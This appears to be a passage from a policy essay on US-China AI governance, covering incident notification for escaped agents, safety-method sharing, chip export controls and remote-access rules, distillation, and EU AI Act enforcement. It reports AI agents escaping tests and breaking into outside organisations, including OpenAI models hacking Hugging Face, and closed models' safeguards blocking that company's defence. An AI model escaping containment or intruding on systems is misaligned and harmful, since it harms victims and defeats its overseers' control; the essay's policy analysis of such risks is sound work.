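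The Chinese officials would want to know whether the agent is definitely off, whether it copied itself anywhere, and which flaw it used to get in. They can compare the addresses with the port's own records for some evidence that the notice is genuine, but they can't check that no copies remain. The Americans may also be reluctant to identify the flaw if nobody has repaired it elsewhere, or if an intelligence agency uses it. The two governments should agree in advance which questions the sender has to answer, so that they don't have to negotiate this while a port is at a standstill.

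An open-weight model would make this much harder. If criminals ran a downloaded copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented servers in Brazil to attack a hospital in Texas, this might count, on Bessent's description, as an incident involving a Chinese model. But neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government would know about it, so they couldn't warn anybody. The American side would have the news to share, and Moonshot could help most in return by advising on how to recognise the model's attacks.

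### Sharing among institutes, companies and researchers

Friendly governments already share testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes.

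For their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result, so two governments might disagree in good faith about whether a model had passed a threshold. Rival states would need to resolve such differences before relying on each other's scores. The exercise also suggests that they could easily begin with a model whose weights are public, as Llama's are, so that nobody has to reveal a secret model.

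China could join that kind of exercise without joining the network. So far, China and the network's members have mostly used each other's public software and models. American and Chinese testers could learn more by running the same tests on the same open-weight model and discussing where their results differ.

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum share more sensitive material. In March 2025, the association's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that discovers a way around its safeguards can warn the others before attackers try it on them. Most of this exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it happens. It also excludes Chinese companies and others outside the forum, which need more persuading to cooperate on safety than the members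 do.

Roytburg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared incident reporting. Their companies have closed models and large safety teams, so they could meet such a requirement more easily than a small open-weight developer.

Researchers from rival countries have had less trouble agreeing. The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities in AI safety. An international group that included Americans and Chinese drew it up at a conference in April 2025 and updated it in 2026. The 2025 edition identified areas of mutual interest, such as measuring risk, where a country gains from a rival's progress, much as competing aircraft makers all gain from fewer crashes. The consensus is useful for choosing subjects that a US-China dialogue could safely discuss, but it doesn't commit any government or company to share its findings.

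### Three objections

Critics of talks with rivals worry that the talks replace action. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with alerts.

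However, there is little evidence that either government dropped a stronger measure because of the talks. The Trump administration tightened its chip rules in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Regular warnings could make stronger rules more likely, because a government that received several a year would find it hard to treat the danger as hypothetical. The objection has more force against the "minimum guardrails", because nobody has defined them and leaders can therefore take credit for them without being accused of breaking them.

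Governments can also withhold warnings or fake them. Withholding is more common. A company may withhold a warning because it fears lawsuits, and a government may do so because it fears embarrassment or a rival's propaganda. The incentive to be honest is strongest when the other side will find out anyway, as in Ningbo, so an incident channel will probably work best for accidents with visible effects abroad.

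A more specific danger with AI is that a government could carry out a cyberattack and then blame an escaped agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of AI intrusions from a rival's territory are accidents and the rest are deliberate state attacks. The rival reports 80% of its accidents, but also falsely reports 30% of its attacks as accidents. A report then raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 10% to only 23%. If the rival falsely reports just 2% of its attacks, a report raises the chance to 82%.

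A government that wants others to believe it in a real emergency therefore has a reason not to use the excuse for a routine operation. It can also support its claim with details that are hard to invent, such as records that match the victim's own. Neither safeguard is reliable enough when the stakes of a single attack are very high.

The third worry is that safety knowledge helps a rival. Jeannette Chu, once the senior American export control attaché in Beijing, has said openly that it could. She argued in July that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going". Chow quotes her as saying that without talks, the United States would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read that have good reason to be careful about what they share.

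Some safety research also makes models better products. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Methods that make an agent follow instructions more reliably would help a rival's army as well as its hospitals.

States sometimes share safety information in order to help a rival. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since better locks on Soviet weapons would make Americans safer too. The United States could similarly benefit from sharing a method for keeping an AI agent inside its test environment, because an escaped Chinese agent could attack American companies.

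Help can also flow in the other direction. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked these attempts. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team fought the attack with an open model from China instead.

The risk of helping a rival is a good reason to be selective about what to share. It is a strong reason to withhold unrepaired flaws and detailed tests for biological weapons, but a much weaker reason to withhold ways to contain an agent. It is hardly a reason to withhold an incident notice, because a time, a list of addresses and a warning to disconnect the cranes won't make anyone's next model more capable.

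## Export controls on chips and computing power

Advanced chips, unlike incident notices, help a rival build a stronger model. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips from Chinese companies. Most of its rules are denial controls, which are export rules meant to keep a good from a recipient regardless of the recipient's safety practices.

### Why chips suit a denial control

Nvidia designs most leading AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines, and American and Japanese companies supply most of the other equipment. A handful of governments can therefore stop a country from buying the chips and make it much harder for it to produce its own.

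Developers also need the chips in enormous numbers. An H100 draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes do. A data centre that large is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. But a single server fits in a van, so finding out how the chips got there is harder than spotting the data centre.

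### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, the main threshold has been 4,800.

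An exporter needs a licence to send a chip above the threshold to a restricted destination. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may apply a presumption of denial, which makes refusal the normal outcome, or consider each application on its merits. Exporters also need a licence to send many or all American goods to organisations on the BIS Entity List. Trusted buyers can get approval in advance, and the bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened this faster route to foreign data centres in 2024.

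The restrictions still apply after a chip is first sold. A dealer in Singapore who legally buys an H100 needs a separate licence to re-export it to Shenzhen. American law also covers many chips that have never been in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule lets BIS control goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia.

The United States still needs help from allies, especially in controlling chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older models too. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own export control list in 2025.

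Export controls on chips depend heavily on the manufacturer, as one failure shows. In 2024, investigators found a TSMC-made component inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. Another Chinese company had apparently placed the order. The think tank CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these components, enough for about a million of Huawei's two-part 910C chips.

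### From the first controls to permitted sales

The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that the controls covered only China and other highly controlled countries. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that the rules didn't cover because its connections to other chips were slower. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first controls, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to the H800, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

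In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted China's own chip production by extending its foreign direct product rules and adding 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its worldwide three-tier rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

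Policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025, the administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, and that summer it agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In response, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips roughly as powerful as the H200. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold. The United States will struggle to convince China that its controls are about safety if it relaxes them for a share of the revenue.

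### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American law regulated where a chip was much more closely than who used it over the internet. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Nvidia chips that Alibaba could not, and rent them to Alibaba. The New York Times reported one such arrangement in the Malaysian state of Johor, where a company called Speedmatrix ran the chips on Alibaba's behalf. American officials began mapping these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

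The Department of Commerce's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes foreign subsidiaries, such as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba.

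"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 newer B200s. At the training speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about seven months to match the computing used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The threshold is also low by earlier standards. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the abandoned 2025 rule treated up to 26.9 million TPP a year for a single recipient as low-risk, though not for Chinese companies.

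Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against evasion. An operator can't split a large order among data centres that work as one network, because the threshold applies to all of them together. It also needs a licence to switch chips bought for European customers to a Chinese customer. The rule still covers American chips when they are inside a foreign-made server.

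The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exemption doesn't cover the requirement on Chinese customers. The cases below show how the two requirements apply together.

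| Hypothetical case | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s to rent to Alibaba | Yes, because of both the destination and the customer |
| An American company buys the same chips for its Malaysian data centre and rents them to Alibaba | Yes, because of the customer |
| A Japanese data centre buys 500 H100s to rent to a Chinese developer | Not under this rule, if the developer is its only Chinese customer |
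| A German data centre switches 2,000 H100s from local customers to a Chinese developer | Yes, at the time of the switch |
| A Japanese data centre runs product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | No, whatever the number of chips |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | No, because the chips never leave the United States |

The exemption for recommendation systems, which choose the next video or product to show someone, could become a problem because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all run very large ones and also develop frontier AI. The department says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security, but someone would have to check what the companies actually use the chips for.

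The gap in the last row exists in practice. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that both the Trump and Biden administrations have let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres. This may be less worrying than the same arrangement in Johor, since American authorities can inspect the building or order the operator to cut off a customer. But it still gives Chinese developers the computing power that the rest of the rule is meant to deny them.

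### Distillation and access to American models

A developer short of chips can save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, which American companies have been trying to stop. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can look for accounts with unusually systematic queries, check customers' identities, and hide a model's detailed reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer. None of these measures is foolproof, because distillation can look much like heavy legitimate use.

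The government has done less to restrict foreign use of the models themselves. The November rule formally abolished the Biden administration's control on closed model weights, which nobody had enforced. BIS has traditionally held that letting foreigners use software on an American server isn't an export if they can't download it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models departed sharply from that view, but it applied to only one company. Washington has been strict and fairly specific about chips, but its policy on access to models has depended on individual orders without published criteria.

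### Congress in December 2026

Congress wants to write tougher controls into law. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 8 December that the annual defence bill included all three measures and was on track to pass within days. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can arms sales, the Chip Security Act would require a way to locate exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking machines.

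A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House separately in January. It would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips, which might also let the agency close the Virginia gap.

The politics favour passing a chip export-control law. Senator Jim Banks said a 3 December hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the "most bipartisan" he had ever taken part in, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). In a poll published the same day, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been less enthusiastic about new restrictions in November. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying "We just need them enforced". The smuggling estimates lend some support to his point about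 enforcement.

### Evidence of effect

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total much higher in *No Red Flags*. The firm's data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts "still ultimately ended up in China". At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million H100s, or fewer chips if many were newer models that use more power. The two figures cover different periods and rest on different methods, so they don't show that smuggling increased sevenfold.

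Chinese output is harder to estimate. In June 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C has about 80% of an H100's processing speed, so the plan is equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. If both that plan and the SemiAnalysis estimate are roughly right, the diverted Nvidia chips equal about two years of Huawei's planned production. Better enforcement might then hurt Chinese developers more than Huawei's growth helps them, at least for a while.

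The best evidence on the November rule comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the model's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

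These reports are plausible, but they describe expectations, and Moonshot expects to lose access completely, which the rule may not cause. Companies also have reasons to tell reporters that a new rule is hurting them. There is also some evidence from the market, where the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. But AI shares were falling over the same period, so lost Chinese demand may explain only part of the drop in rental prices.

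Z.ai is already adapting. On 23 November, it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* makes the outlook sound much worse. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. That gap would be significantly wider than the four to seven months that recent tests found for hacking, but it would hardly end Chinese work on frontier AI.

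### Do the controls buy time for safety?

The official case for the November rule is based on national security concerns, including weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. Many people concerned about AI safety support chip controls for another reason, to give careful developers and governments more time to prepare. For this to work, the controls must reduce the computing power that other developers can get, and the shortage must delay their development of dangerous capabilities. Somebody must then use the delay to make the world safer, and the controls must not cause enough harm elsewhere to cancel the benefit.

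There is a strong case that export controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies, which would have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them in Johor, Malaysia, if they could buy all they wanted at home. Given the smuggling and the permitted sales, the reduction is probably smaller than policymakers hoped.

A shortage of computing power doesn't delay every capability equally, since followers such as Moonshot have matched leading models with far less of it. Distillation is one way to do that, so preventing distillation and restricting chips could achieve more together than separately. A follower also needs chips to run many copies of a model for research or for customers, so a shortage may limit how widely it can use a dangerous capability even without delaying when it first develops that capability.

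Moonshot's forecast allows a rough estimate of the delay. If each major release is four months behind the American leaders at launch, then falls a month further behind each month until the next one, the average lag is seven months with six months between releases and ten months with twelve. With the longer interval, the lag reaches sixteen months just before a new release. Doubling the interval would thus add about three months to the average lag, or less if another Chinese developer released a comparable model in between. The extra time would mainly help people who repair software.

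The argument is weakest on how companies will use the delay. Anthropic used its lead with Mythos to help defenders, and OpenAI paused some training in August 2026. But American companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the year, and nothing in the chip rules requires them to use any of the extra time for safety. A longer lead lets a company slow down, as Dario Amodei has said, but it equally lets the company keep racing and finish further ahead. Controls would improve safety more reliably if the government that imposed them also required its own developers to use the time for it.

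### The price of denial

Export controls that simply deny chips give the targeted developers no reason to adopt safeguards. Moonshot filtered hacking data out of K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai delayed a release for extra testing, but neither company could expect more chips in return. The controls may also discourage safeguards by making computing power scarcer. Monitoring like OpenAI's uses extra chips, which are harder to spare for a developer that is already short of them.

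Supporters can fairly reply that the controls are meant to limit capability and that other policies can encourage safeguards. Moonshot and Z.ai also took their precautions while the controls were in force, so the controls don't prevent developers from taking them. This reply would be stronger if Washington offered developers something for being careful. The November rule provides for case-by-case review of applications, which may give officials room to do that, but the department justifies the rule by citing military and intelligence threats and hasn't promised to reward careful developers.

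Controls also encourage China to build its own chip supply. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, even if the chips are worse, and its purchases help fund better ones. Meituan's success without Nvidia hardware suggests this shift is well under way. Once Chinese chips are good enough, the United States can no longer slow Chinese developers by withholding American ones, and it loses a source of information about how much computing power they have.

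However, Beijing was spending heavily on self-sufficiency long before October 2022, so the controls can't be responsible for all of its progress. The restrictions on chipmaking machines also slow that progress, which is a good reason to prioritize them over restrictions on the chips themselves. The worst policy may be the one Washington followed in 2025, when it repeatedly threatened to cut off sales and then allowed them. This gave Chinese companies good reason to look for other suppliers while they could still buy American chips.

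The damage to trust is harder to measure. The rule came out on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The Treasury's role probably made the damage worse, because Chinese officials discuss AI accidents with the same department that just restricted their companies' computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

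An export control that lengthens the lead doesn't automatically make the race safer, because it can also increase enmity. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model where capabilities are public, safety is the lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If controls raise the lead to 0.45 but also raise enmity to 0.75, safety is still 0.6. Nobody can measure enmity between governments this precisely.

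Still, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead, and Bessent's decision to keep chip controls out of the incident channel seems to have worked so far. An agreement to limit training or admit inspectors would require far more trust, and Chinese negotiators would reasonably ask whether the United States wanted to make the race safer or just extend its lead.

Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January. If the department refuses most of those licences, Chinese developers could lose much of their overseas computing power within weeks of the truce ending.

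## Making access to chips, models and markets conditional on safety rules

The American government could supply computing power to Chinese developers that adopt safeguards, instead of refusing it to careful and careless ones alike. Conditional access means opening chips, models or markets only to those who accept stated safety rules. Developers that are refused chips outright can wait, smuggle them or build up their own supply. Conditional access also lets them qualify by changing their conduct, so it can spread safety practices as well as delay a rival.

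Aviation regulators have made market access conditional on safety rules for decades. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international safety standards, and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico amended its aviation law and improved its oversight, and the FAA lifted the restriction in September 2023.

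Conditional access to AI can work only if suppliers publish criteria that outsiders can meet, and restore access once they meet them. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models came with no published criteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that keeps the best AI from everyone outside a small group of American allies, and careful testing wouldn't get a country into that group.

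A condition can also change conduct without making AI safer. In 2024, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment to get American investment and technology. The Center for a New American Security (2025) recommends building data centres in the Gulf with security safeguards. It also wants those safeguards to stop the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power, an aim closer to denying access.

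### Certifying whole states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed design, an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. A state would qualify if its laws included the agreed minimum standards and its regulators could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those states.

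The standards could require three kinds of licence. A company would need one to develop and deploy each model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and another to operate as a developer of such models. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The model threshold is a tenth of the European one, so it would have covered Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

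National regulators would inspect their own companies, and the international body would check the regulators. American developers would therefore not have to show their training methods to Chinese officials, nor Chinese developers to American officials. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the international body to monitor companies for them. But a regulator may be lenient with a national champion, and the international body might miss this if it sees only well-written rules.

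When sanctions are needed, each country usually hopes the others will bear the costs of imposing them. To address this, Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept selling chips to an outsider would then risk losing its own certificate, so states would enforce the restrictions by default. But the arrangement could unravel quickly if one of the largest markets left.

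Some evidence suggests that trade provisions help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak rules against money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. However, they concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell, and it could be just as hard to tell whether certified AI laws work.

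There is also no agreed standard to certify. CSIS compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar agreement on subject matter but differences on nearly everything else. For example, only the EU and South Korea combine a definition based on the model itself with a numerical threshold. The four elements CSIS found could be a first minimum standard, but a rather weak one, since companies would still set their own thresholds.

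### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes starting with the countries that already control the chips. O'Keefe notes that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain.

Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping dangerous capabilities from non-members. The benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

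The group could begin as something like COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War. It would be quicker to set up than a global certification body because its first members already cooperate on chips. But COCOM existed to deny technology to the Soviet bloc, and a successor would have to work hard to convince China that it could earn membership through good conduct. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

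### Sharing benefits without losing control of them

Safety conditions are more attractive to a country if membership gives it something new as well as protecting it from exclusion. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources for AI development, sharing access to AI systems and sharing money. O'Keefe warns that a country could take shared chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. The forms of sharing differ a lot in how easily a country could keep the benefits after leaving.

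| What members share | What a country keeps if it breaks the rules |
|---|---|
| Chips | The chips, until they wear out or become obsolete |
| Training methods and expertise | Everything it has learned |
| Open weights | The model, permanently |
| Access to a closed model through an API | Nothing, once the supplier switches it off |
| Money | What it has already received, but no further payments |

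API access seems to suit suppliers best and recipients least, because the supplier can withdraw it. After the American order of June 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned American officials and AI executives at the G7 summit about a country that could cut off access overnight. Poorer countries with less influence in Washington have more reason to worry than France does. Money avoids the problem for both sides, since the recipient can spend it on hospitals or power lines and the supplier hands over no dangerous capability.

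Some proposals are vague about what members would receive, though a government asked to give up the most powerful AI would probably want to know how much it would receive and when. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) treats shared benefits as a central reason for states to join a single international AI project, but leaves open how they would be distributed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, would commit states only to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to spread the benefits.

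### What worked in the ozone and nuclear agreements

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs in refrigerators and aerosols. From 1990, its members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports too. They later restricted trade in products containing the chemicals. A country that exported refrigerators therefore risked losing customers if it didn't join. But a non-member could keep trading if the members found that it followed the rules anyway.

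The members also encouraged cooperation by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990, richer members agreed to a fund to cover those countries' costs, starting at $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

It is hard to say how much of this the trade measures caused, because the money and the substitutes arrived at about the same time. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell the replacements, so they had less reason to resist. Frontier AI has a partial equivalent in models with safeguards. Most customers lose very little if a model refuses to help with pathogens, so a model with safeguards is a good substitute for them, but not for a government that wants the model precisely because it can break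 into foreign networks.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers a different bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament in good faith. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Access to reactors is only one reason the number stayed so low. American security guarantees probably mattered more to countries such as West Germany and Japan, and nobody is offering an equivalent to those guarantees for AI.

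In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules, but the group did not make inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities a general condition of supply until 1992. In 2008, it exempted India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India made some commitments in return, but other countries could see that a country with a large enough market might get the benefits of membership in the treaty without giving up its weapons.

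### How European law reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act is the main working example of conditional market access for frontier AI. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement"), explains that the Act covers foreign providers if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organisations use their systems' output there. A company in Hangzhou that sells model access to a Belgian bank therefore has much the same duties as the French developer Mistral.

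Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation, give other businesses the information they need to build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

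A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. The European Commission promises signatories "streamlined compliance" (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety chapter requires developers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

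The code is even meant to regulate safety culture. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must say who is responsible for overseeing and managing risk, give those people enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Regulators will find it much harder to tell whether a junior engineer could stop a release in practice than to check an organisation chart and a budget.

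*GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose AI in February 2026. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article from about the same time, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha and Mistral among them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek declined to sign.

The Seoul commitments have a similar coverage gap, but a company that ignored them was under no obligation. A company that refuses the European code must still obey the law and show its compliance in some other way. The code also doesn't generally require companies to publish their full frameworks, so Mistral may have given the AI Office one that outsiders have never seen.

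### European enforcement in late 2026

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The Office expected companies to have their documents ready and a representative in place.

In October, the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Campaigners urged the Commission to follow up with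 evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. So far, the Commission appears to have taken no enforcement action beyond asking questions.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The main difficulty is probably that its duties apply to models on the European market, while companies may run their most dangerous tests before release. Conditional market access is less effective at controlling what a developer does in its own laboratory, even though an escaped agent can cause damage in Europe without anyone selling it there.

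Regulators also have limited capacity. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. If regulators rely on developers to report their own accidents, they can't easily tell whether a company that reports few is careful or just isn't disclosing them.

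### Open-weight models in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-weight models don't have to supply most of the technical documentation or appoint a representative if the model has a genuinely free licence and carries no systemic risk. They still have duties on copyright and training data. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, puts the threshold at 70 billion parameters, but the Act contains no such cut-off. It classifies a model as carrying systemic risk based on training compute or a decision by the Commission to designate it.

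This leaves a large gap, because very capable open models such as Kimi K2.5 can fall below the compute threshold. The Commission should probably use its power to designate the most capable of them.

The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no European assets. It can order the developer to withdraw the model, but that won't remove copies that have already been downloaded. The EU has more influence over the European businesses that build products on those copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that builds a model into a product for the European market can inherit the provider's duties if the developer has clearly excluded Europe from the model's distribution.

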